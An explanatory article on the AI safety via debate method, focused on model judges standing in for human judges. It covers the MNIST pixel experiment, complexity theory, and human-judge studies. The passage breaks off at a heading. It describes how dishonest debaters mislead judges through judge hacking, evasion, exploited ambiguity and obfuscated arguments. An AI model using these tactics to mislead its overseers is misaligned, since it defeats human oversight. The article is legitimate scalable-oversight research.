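# Model judges in place of human judges in AI debate experiments

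## What does the judge do in a debate experiment, and why replace a person with a model?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, with a human judge in mind. Many experiments since then have used a machine-learning model as the judge instead. By October 2026 the practice was ordinary enough that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, defined the judge from the outset as either a human or a weaker model.

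A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and an AI system can learn them by imitation. People can't perform other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good attempt, so a system can learn from their preferences between attempts. On harder tasks, a person can't tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle or the answer too complicated. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight. Debate addresses this problem by giving a second AI system a reason to find the flaw and point it out. The first system can then point out a flaw in the objection, and so on, until the dispute comes down to something a person can settle.

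### The game and its verdict

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

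The judge needs to be told what winning means, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, and the judge may already be inclined to give him the win because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge hadn't thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, each time because they hadn't yet heard the next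 fact.

Neither debater in this exchange lists the beaches or the February temperatures, and a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through has conceded. The full case for an answer would be an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the judge sees only one path through it. The hope is that two strong opponents will choose a path from which the judge can infer which side the whole tree favors.

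Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need, makes this idea more precise. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a function H that runs in polynomial time (roughly, fast enough to be practical) and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. Answering a question q alone, H can settle problems in the class P. If an AI system supplies a supporting argument x and H only has to check it, the condition for a "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x), and the class grows to NP. If an opponent can then give any reply y, the system needs an argument that survives every reply, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds a quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

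The judge needs to do little work to settle a debate about, for example, how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that the counts add up at each step and, at the end, whether that number is prime.

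The theorem requires optimal debaters and a judge, already a machine, that makes no mistake on the last step. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Their method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical claim.

The verdict matters because it is the training signal. After training, a system can stop after the second step and give its answer without a debate. The training debates shape that answer only through who won them. Random mistakes by the judge add noise to the signal. Systematic errors, which recur predictably, are more serious because a debater can learn to cause them. For example, if a judge tends to favour the more confident speaker, training will reward confidence whether or not that speaker is right. Winning by exploiting such errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. It can happen with a human or a model judge,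 but there is no reason to assume that the two have the same errors to exploit.

### What a verdict is compared with

In the method as designed, debaters choose what to argue for, so nobody has to lie. Experiments usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. The experimenters, who know which answer is correct, count how often the judge chooses it. Irving and colleagues' rationale is that if the honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should end up honest.

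Such a count is hard to interpret without a comparison, since the judge may have known the answer beforehand. One comparison is direct answering, where the judge sees the question and the candidate answers but hears no argument. This helps identify human judges who already know the subject and language models that saw the answer in their training data. Carro and colleagues check for prior knowledge by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

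The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is right, and the judge can ask it questions. If judges are no more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the second debater isn't helping them. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a simulation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people rate a system's output without an opponent to criticise it. In their version, the consultant argues for each of two statements in separate runs, so it defends a false statement in half of them, and a judge who always believed it would be right exactly half the time.

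An experiment also has to put the judge at some disadvantage to the debaters, because otherwise it doesn't test whether a weaker judge can oversee stronger debaters. This was hard to arrange in 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters more information than the judge, and limited how much of it they could pass on. This setup is called information asymmetry, and the hidden material may be an image, a story or an encyclopedia page. It works only if some of what reaches the judge is guaranteed to be genuine, since the judge otherwise has no way to check which debater is right.

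With capability asymmetry, the debaters reason better or know more than the judge, and nothing is hidden artificially. This is closer to the situation debate was invented for, but harder to measure. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, for both debaters. Their judges were people without expertise in the topics and a range of language models that score lower on general benchmarks. They report that the gap was widest for the people and the open-source models and narrowest for the proprietary models, though they concede that benchmark scores are a limited measure of it.

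### Kinds of stand-in judge, and what they are for

A stand-in judge is any model that replaces a human judge in an experiment or in training. Stand-in judges differ mainly in what they learned from.

A task-trained judge learns from correct answers to the task. The one machine experiment of 2018 used such a judge, a small classifier of handwritten digits. This kind of training includes no examples of people weighing arguments, and it requires correct answers, which will be missing for the questions debate is meant to answer.

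A prompted judge is a general language model that researchers give written instructions to read a debate and choose a winner. It is usually weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues used prompted judges ranging from a Google model with four billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A prompted judge has been trained on a great deal of human writing, including arguments, but it may not decide a given debate as a person would.

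A verdict-trained judge learns to predict the verdicts that people give on debates. Irving and colleagues proposed one in 2018 to save human time. People would judge some of the debates, and a model would learn from their verdicts and judge most of the rest. They argued that because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, the model would not need to be as capable as the debaters and could learn from less data. They also suggested a simple way to check the model, by showing the same debate to it and to a person and seeing whether they agree.

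How reliable a model judge must be depends on its use. For a quick test of whether a new debate rule helps, the judge needs to respond to the rule roughly as people would, but it can be wrong about many individual debates. A judge that supplies the reward in training must be more reliable, because training constantly pushes the debaters to find its mistakes. The most demanding use is to treat the model's verdict as final, without relying on human verdicts to support it. A model that gives most of the verdicts in training isn't necessarily being used this way, since people may still supply the verdicts it learns from and check its verdicts against their own. These uses are easy to confuse, and a result that supports one may provide very little evidence for the others.

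### Why researchers make the substitution

The most obvious reason to replace human judges with models is that people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by models. The human judges took part in five experiments and the models in more than forty. Human attention also limits the length of debates. Each debater in the study had three turns and was told to stay within 100 words a turn, so that the human judges would keep reading. A debate on a subject such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) was therefore about 600 words long at most.

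Training needs far more verdicts than an experiment does. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes one approach to alignment in which people answer many questions about what they want and a model learns from the answers. The debaters in the digit experiment did no learning, but they chose each move by running 10,000 trial continuations of the game, and the judge scored the end of each one. A six-move game therefore used about 60,000 judgements, more than any human judge could have provided.

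Model judges also make experiments easier to repeat. A person who has read one debate about supersonic aircraft comes to the next one with changed beliefs, which is why Carro and colleagues showed each participant only one debate. A model with fixed weights starts afresh every time, so researchers can give it the same question under ten versions of the rules and attribute any differences in its judgments to the rules or to randomness in its output.

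Researchers can also choose how capable a model judge is, which may be the best scientific reason for using one. Debate is meant to keep working as the debaters become more capable than the judge. Testing this requires varying the gap in ability, which researchers can do by swapping a large judge model for a small one. Carro and colleagues even induced particular prior beliefs in some of their model judges. Researchers have less control over human judges, since they can recruit experts or non-experts but can't adjust one person's ability at will.

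Another reason for the first model judge, which no longer applies, was that the machine debaters of 2018 couldn't debate in natural language. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post of 3 May that presented the research to a wider public, called the language models of the day insufficient for such debates. Irving and colleagues would have liked to combine machine debaters with human judges. Instead, people played all the roles in an informal game that mixed talk with images, and machines played all the roles in a game about images alone.

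OpenAI regarded this arrangement as temporary. Among the work's limitations, it wrote in the post that the judges "should eventually be humans (or models trained from sparse human judgements)" and not "ML models that metaphorically represent humans". This allows models trained on human verdicts but excludes judges like the digit classifier. It doesn't settle whether prompted language models, which now do much of the judging in experiments, would qualify. They are not human, and any human feedback used to train them did not usually consist of verdicts on debates. OpenAI wrote the post before language models were good enough to judge debates.

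Six years later, the judge had replaced the debaters as the weak point. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reviewed their team's work, including debate experiments with model judges that had produced worse results than theory suggested. They had the impression that the debaters' arguments were quite good but that the models were poor at judging them. The team was therefore training its model judges to be better proxies for human judges, and planned to train the debaters afterwards.

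In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a reader asked what would happen once no human judge was good enough to learn from. A member of the team replied that they trained weak models as judges mainly to iterate faster on the research, and that they imagined using human judges when aligning a model in practice. The reply left open the possibility of using model judges even then, but only after "significantly more validation of the LLM judges". Whether the team has since done that validation is not public. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of the team's effort on oversight now goes into experiments with various forms of debate, none of them yet published. They say the aim is to enable "weak overseers", a term that could cover people or models, to provide good incentives to strong AI systems during training.

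## How did the first model judge work, and what did it show?

Irving and colleagues trained the first model judge, the digit classifier, on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Debate is meant for situations in which the AI systems can see the whole of a problem and the judge can't. The experiment reproduced this gap by showing the debaters a whole image and the judge only four or six of its pixels.

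### The judge and the rules

The judge was a convolutional network, a common kind of neural network for images, and its design came almost unchanged from a software tutorial. It took in two grids, one marking which pixels were visible and the other giving their brightness, and produced a score for each of the ten digits. During training it received random selections of nonzero (inked) pixels and learned to name the digit they came from. It was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

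Irving and colleagues then froze both networks so that the debates could not change them. Training the judge alongside the debaters would have meant giving it the correct digit after each game, which nobody could do in a real debate. A judge whose strategy is tuned to the debaters' can also do well without using informative features. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) constructs an artificial data set on which the judge and the honest side of a debate can cooperate perfectly in this way.

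In each game, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. They declared their digits and then took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the network only by choosing which pixels to reveal. After the last pixel, the network scored each digit from the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scored higher won, regardless of the scores of the other eight digits. The network's input didn't include the debaters' claims or who had revealed each pixel.

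One game in OpenAI's blog post uses an image of a 5. Alice, the liar, claims it is a 6, and Bob claims it is a 5. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6 equally well. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. After six pixels the judge picks 5, and Bob wins. OpenAI took from such games the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

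The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which devotes most of its trial continuations (here 10,000 per move) to the moves that have done well so far. Since the judge scored every continuation, the liar could search for combinations of pixels on which this particular network fails. The test was demanding because the honest debater's wins came against a capable opponent.

A liar who has to name a digit in advance should choose the wrong digit most likely to win. To model this, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. Picking the best of nine noisy results overstates the liar's success, so they also played each lie three times and averaged the results. This took 27 games per image, or roughly 1.6 million judgements in the six-pixel version.

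### The results, and what to compare them with

The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four when the liar had to commit to a digit. Irving and colleagues also tried a version without commitment, in which the judge picks the digit with the highest of all ten scores and any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar. The liar can then push the judge towards an 8 in one line of play and towards a 3 in another. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

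| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The abstract of "AI safety via debate" gives the figures with commitment, but the figures without it are more directly comparable to the judge's unaided accuracy. In both the unaided test and debate without commitment, the judge picks the highest of ten scores. The only difference is that the debaters choose the pixels instead of having them picked at random. Debate without commitment raises accuracy by 15.0 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

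Commitment changes the task too, because the judge now compares two digits and ignores the rest. Letting the liar use the best of nine lies partly offsets this. But in each of those nine games the honest debater can pick pixels to defeat one particular lie, whereas without commitment the same few pixels have to rule out all nine. The larger gains of 29.5 and 37.0 points therefore combine the effects of better evidence and an easier question, so 59.4% isn't the right baseline for debates with commitment. Irving and colleagues still have a good reason to use the rule, since they consider it closer to the method they intend, in which a debater who changes its answer loses.

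In the debates, the judge's errors clustered on 8 and 9, and the liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily. When the judge saw random pixels instead, its errors had no obvious pattern. The likely cause is the rule that debaters can reveal only nonzero pixels. Much of the ink in a 5 is in places where an 8 would also have ink, and the two differ mostly in the strokes that a 5 lacks. An honest debater could refute the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules don't allow it. This systematic error comes from the judge and the rules together, and the search found it without anyone pointing it out.

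The 2018 experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it couldn't show whether the second debater was needed. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a blog post, adds this condition in a modified version of the experiment. Each image is divided into 36 cells, and the judge sees four. A consultant chooses a digit and the four cells that best support it. In the debate version, an opponent chooses half of the cells and tries to lower the judge's score for the first debater's digit. The main measure is how often the consultant or first debater chooses the correct digit, since that digit would be the system's answer in use.

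On ordinary MNIST, with a frozen judge and exhaustive search, the consultant chose the correct digit 90.4% of the time and the first debater about 95.3% of the time. The same judge named the digit correctly 60.6% of the time from one random selection of cells, a weak baseline but the only one used in 2018. Averaging the judge's output over every possible selection of four cells gave 93.5% accuracy, so much of the apparent gain from debate was available without any debater.

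The opponent mattered more on a version of MNIST altered so that a simple linear classifier couldn't tell the digits apart. Accuracy under consultancy dropped to 72.0%, because the consultant could find rare selections of cells that fooled the judge. Debate stayed at about 93%, though plain averaging still did slightly better at 94.7%. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* interprets the opponent as mostly limiting how far a frozen judge's errors can be exploited. Debate's advantage disappeared when the judge trained on the evidence that each set of rules produced and also saw the claimed digits. On ordinary MNIST, consultancy then reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The networks were small and the images simple, and a more capable judge might make better use of an opponent. Still, after the rerun, it is hard to treat the 2018 result as evidence for the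 theory that accompanied it.

### The judge in the theory

In that theory, the judge is an error-free function H, and optimal debate with H as judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. One such problem is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of the process at any single moment stays reasonably small.

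The proof uses a standard result in complexity theory, that any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE is equivalent to a statement of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), for some polynomial-time check H and a polynomial number of steps. In the debate, Alice picks each value after a "there exists" (∃), Bob picks each value after a "for all" (∀), and H checks the values at the end. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob picks, and if it's false, Bob can win whatever Alice picks.

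Irving and colleagues compare H answering alone to supervised learning, where a system learns from correct answers, and they compare H checking a single system's answer to reinforcement learning. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later proved that the judge can do even less work. For a question of n bits, the judge needs to read only about log n bits of the debate, so doubling the question's length adds only a constant amount of reading.

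The theorem is that for each problem in PSPACE there is some judge, H, that makes debate work, so the person proving it can choose a judge to suit the problem. It doesn't establish which problems debate can settle with a given judge, such as an ordinary person. Irving and colleagues suggest that there is some threshold of judging ability above which the only practical limit is the capacity of the AI systems, but they consider it an open question whether people are above that threshold.

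The digit classifier isn't an example of H either. The theory assumes a judge that has limited computing power but otherwise judges as well as the rules allow. The classifier made many errors, and it was trained on random pixels, while the debaters showed it pixels they had selected to win. For this reason, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* argues for training the judge on the debates themselves. The argument for freezing the judge is that a real debate has no answer key to train on. Both designs are reasonable, since a trained judge tests whether the mechanism in the theory works at all, and a frozen one is closer to a judge whose flaws the experimenter has to accept.

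### What a classifier can and can't test

The experiment tested whether an honest debater can win before a judge too limited to answer well alone. The honest side won most of the games, which shows that the incentive to be honest can work with one judge, on one task, under favourable rules of evidence. Using a classifier as the judge was a fair test because the claim could easily have failed. If the liar had won most of the games even with every pixel guaranteed to be genuine, there would have been little reason to expect better results from debates in which the debaters can also make false statements.

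The classifier provides no evidence about whether people are good enough judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published later the same year, called the digit results promising but asked whether people could judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. The digit experiment can't answer that question because its debaters could mislead the judge only through their selection of pixels, with no way to flatter it or sound authoritative.

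Debates in natural language bring other difficulties. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. In principle, a person who knows basic logic could check the inference without knowing what a functor is. Only an experiment with people could show whether they do this reliably or miss a flaw hidden in unfamiliar words.

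People also bring prior beliefs to a debate. They tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true instead of by whether it is valid, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both AI systems accept but the judge doesn't. The classifier makes recurring errors, as the 8s and 9s show, but it has no opinions about the subject that an argument would have to overcome. It has no values either, so experiments with it can't test what happens when a judge's first reaction to a moral question is mistaken.

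The classifier also can't ask a debater to explain something, and unlike a person, it doesn't get tired. A person might follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. Irving and colleagues note that such a judge is still adequate in theory, as long as each step can be checked in isolation, but they suspect that people would judge less well this way. They don't report comparing the classifier with people who saw the same six pixels. They propose a test of agreement for a different kind of stand-in, a model trained on human verdicts.

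### When honesty is the winning strategy

The digit experiment showed that honesty can win. To find out when to expect this, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. In this model, a world is a long list of features with values between 0 and 1, much as an image is a list of pixels. The question is what value some function f of those features takes. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals one feature per round for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. The judge's final belief is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit what it has seen, weighted by how likely each world is. The debater whose answer is closer to that belief does better.

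If f depends on at most N features, the truth wins. Either debater can reveal every relevant feature without help, so neither can profit from a false answer. The guarantee ends abruptly, because a question that depends on N + 1 features can produce the largest possible error in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways in which this happens:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. If a claim is true only because every one of K features equals 1, the honest debater has to reveal all K, and the liar can simply reveal irrelevant ones until time runs out.
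- Some debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, a single hidden feature can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects most features to be 0 will swing from one confident belief to the opposite one each time a 1 appears.
- Some evidence is a distraction. A liar can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater has to spend a turn on the solution, much as Bob had to explain that an expedited passport takes two weeks.

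The lies about 8 and 9 resemble the unfair questions, except that in the digit game the honest debater couldn't reveal the missing strokes no matter how many turns it had.

Other questions are easier. When each feature is an independent piece of evidence, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are, their effects on the judge's belief add up when measured in log odds. Each debater's best strategy is then to present its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The remaining error is the difference between the unused evidence on the two sides. Debate can also get close to the truth early if a few features matter much more than the rest. In one version, where each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature and each feature has half the influence of the one before, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is a bound on how much the answer can vary. After nine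 rounds, the error is at most L/8.

Kovařík and Carey also give a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the right answer. If reversing the speaking order greatly changes who wins, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. The digit experiment doesn't fit their model exactly, because it assigned one side a lie, but the test is still informative. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, the gap was only 2.9 points. This smaller gap is better evidence for the commitment rule than the comparison with random pixels.

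The judge in this model is also an idealised stand-in. It has the correct probability for each possible world and updates correctly, except that it treats the features as if nobody had selected them strategically. The frozen classifier has the same flaw. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but warn that the failures they found in worst cases might become normal with a biased judge.

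Most theory since then has been about limits on the debaters. The 2018 framework assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater with exponentially more computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains a further obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. In the classic form of debate, a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw.

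Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with this by limiting how fragile an argument may be. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under their rules, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Honesty is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does, provided the question can be broken down into arguments robust enough to pass this test.

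A person still makes the final decision in this scheme, but Li and colleagues model that person as an oracle that takes a question and returns yes or no. They observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. They also prove that no rules relying only on such an oracle can do substantially better than theirs on the questions they consider. To extend the guarantees further, theorists would have to assume something more specific about how people judge.

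## What have experiments with human judges found?

Anyone who trains AI systems through debate needs to know how well real people judge, although theorists can treat the judge as an oracle. This was hard to test in 2018 because machines couldn't yet debate in ordinary language. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed keeping the human judge and having people play the AI systems, whereas the digit experiment had kept machine debaters and replaced the human judge. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine, but their participants would know about the substitution.

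### The threshold hypothesis

Irving and Askell think debate can amplify either a judge's good reasoning or a judge's bias. Judges who set aside a bias once someone points it out may reason much better with two debaters' help than they could alone. Other judges accept any statement that agrees with their bias. Debaters who want to win will then supply such statements, and the verdicts may be more biased than the judge's own first guess. If this is right, debate works only with judges above some level of ability.

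Irving and Askell call this model "only intuition" and mention two ways it could be wrong. There may be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They didn't know whether most people would be above or below the threshold, but they had some hope that training would help. The Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasting, found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief lessons in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results even a year or two later. A similar programme might find or train "superjudges".

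Experiments with human judges also need skilled liars, because an honest debater who beats a clumsy liar might still have lost to a more practised one. Human liars also give themselves away in ways an AI system might not, for example by taking longer to answer.

Both problems affect the informal game that researchers at OpenAI played in 2018. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They talk to the judge and draw rectangles on a blank background, and each may reveal one pixel per game. If one debater, Alice, claims that a certain pixel is green and the other, Bob, knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, the judge can believe her. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it's a blade of grass with a dog behind it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top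 or bottom of a thinner rectangle. The disagreement narrows until revealing one pixel can settle it.

The honest player usually won, and the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when everyone knew how to play. They left a formal experiment for later. Irving and Askell were wary of drawing strong conclusions from these games, because a judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. An honest player can do this easily and a human liar can't, but the human liar's failure reveals little about a machine that lies fluently.

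Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One question was whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected a simple mistake. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

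### How liars won the physics debates

OpenAI began more systematic work in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. The puzzles need little mathematics but a good grasp of unfamiliar concepts. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

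At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who answered directly or after reading a single explanation, right or wrong. But such workers tend to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even very smart and motivated people who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. The team then gave up on statistical comparisons and set a target that judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Debates fell short of this target, and most of the work went into finding out why.

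Liars often won by being evasive. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered. A liar could also break the problem down incorrectly, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking the liar's breakdown seemed to do worse than one who got to present their own argument.

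Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. In each round the debaters picked one disputed claim, the next round dealt only with that claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim. These rules made ambiguity a bigger problem. One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air is gone, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the liar used the meaning that made that step true. This trick was difficult to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

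The remedy was a form of cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. Human debaters can approximate this by playing in teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside the room. A dishonest debater then has to settle on one meaning from the start or risk a visible contradiction. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in practice. In theory, it extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class.

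Another tactic that still worked after all these changes was the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how to build one. The dishonest debater picks a substantial sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defend the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false premises to defend almost anything. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

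When a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a hidden error, the honest debater may only be able to say that there must be an error somewhere. A liar can say the same about a long, correct argument, so a judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. In both, nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct flawed arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were unwieldy too. Two had already reached around 30 steps with less than half written, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step.

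A more attentive judge might notice evasion or a shift in meaning, but attention helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater can't point to a specific flaw. Replacing the human judge with a model wouldn't solve this problem unless the model could find errors that the debaters couldn't, in which case it would no longer be weaker than they are.

### Reading comprehension

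In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) at New York University tested whether debate helps ordinary readers answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole text saw both arguments, but these didn't help them.

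With only one turn each, the two sides could not answer each other. Six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

A partly overlapping group at the university then got a positive result. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. The questions were about old science-fiction stories and came from QuALITY, the data set that Parrish and colleagues had used. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while readers with unlimited time got them right. The judges never saw the story.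 Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could put questions to the debaters, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who declares the answers equally likely at the outset and stops scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses more than 6 points. The formula rewards honest reporting of uncertainty, and the small charge per round discourages judges from asking for the whole story piece by piece.

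Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. They tested each method with human experts and with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and people judged all 413 sessions.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
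| GPT-4 | debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, and the debates were shorter. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remains so after adjusting for which judges took part (p = 0.0487). Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, so they didn't assign sessions to the two formats at random. The result is encouraging but worth repeating with a larger group.

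Judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping there, mostly because the scoring penalized extra rounds. Judges were also overconfident. Even in human debates, those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Such errors would affect a training method that used the judge's stated confidence as its reward, even if most of the verdicts were correct.

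With GPT-4 arguing, adding a second debater made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. The model quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and kept repeating the same quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges in 40% of sessions. Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The averages fit this, but the differences between GPT-4's debates and the human sessions were not significant. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill, because it had been trained to be helpful and honest.

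### Why the reading results differ
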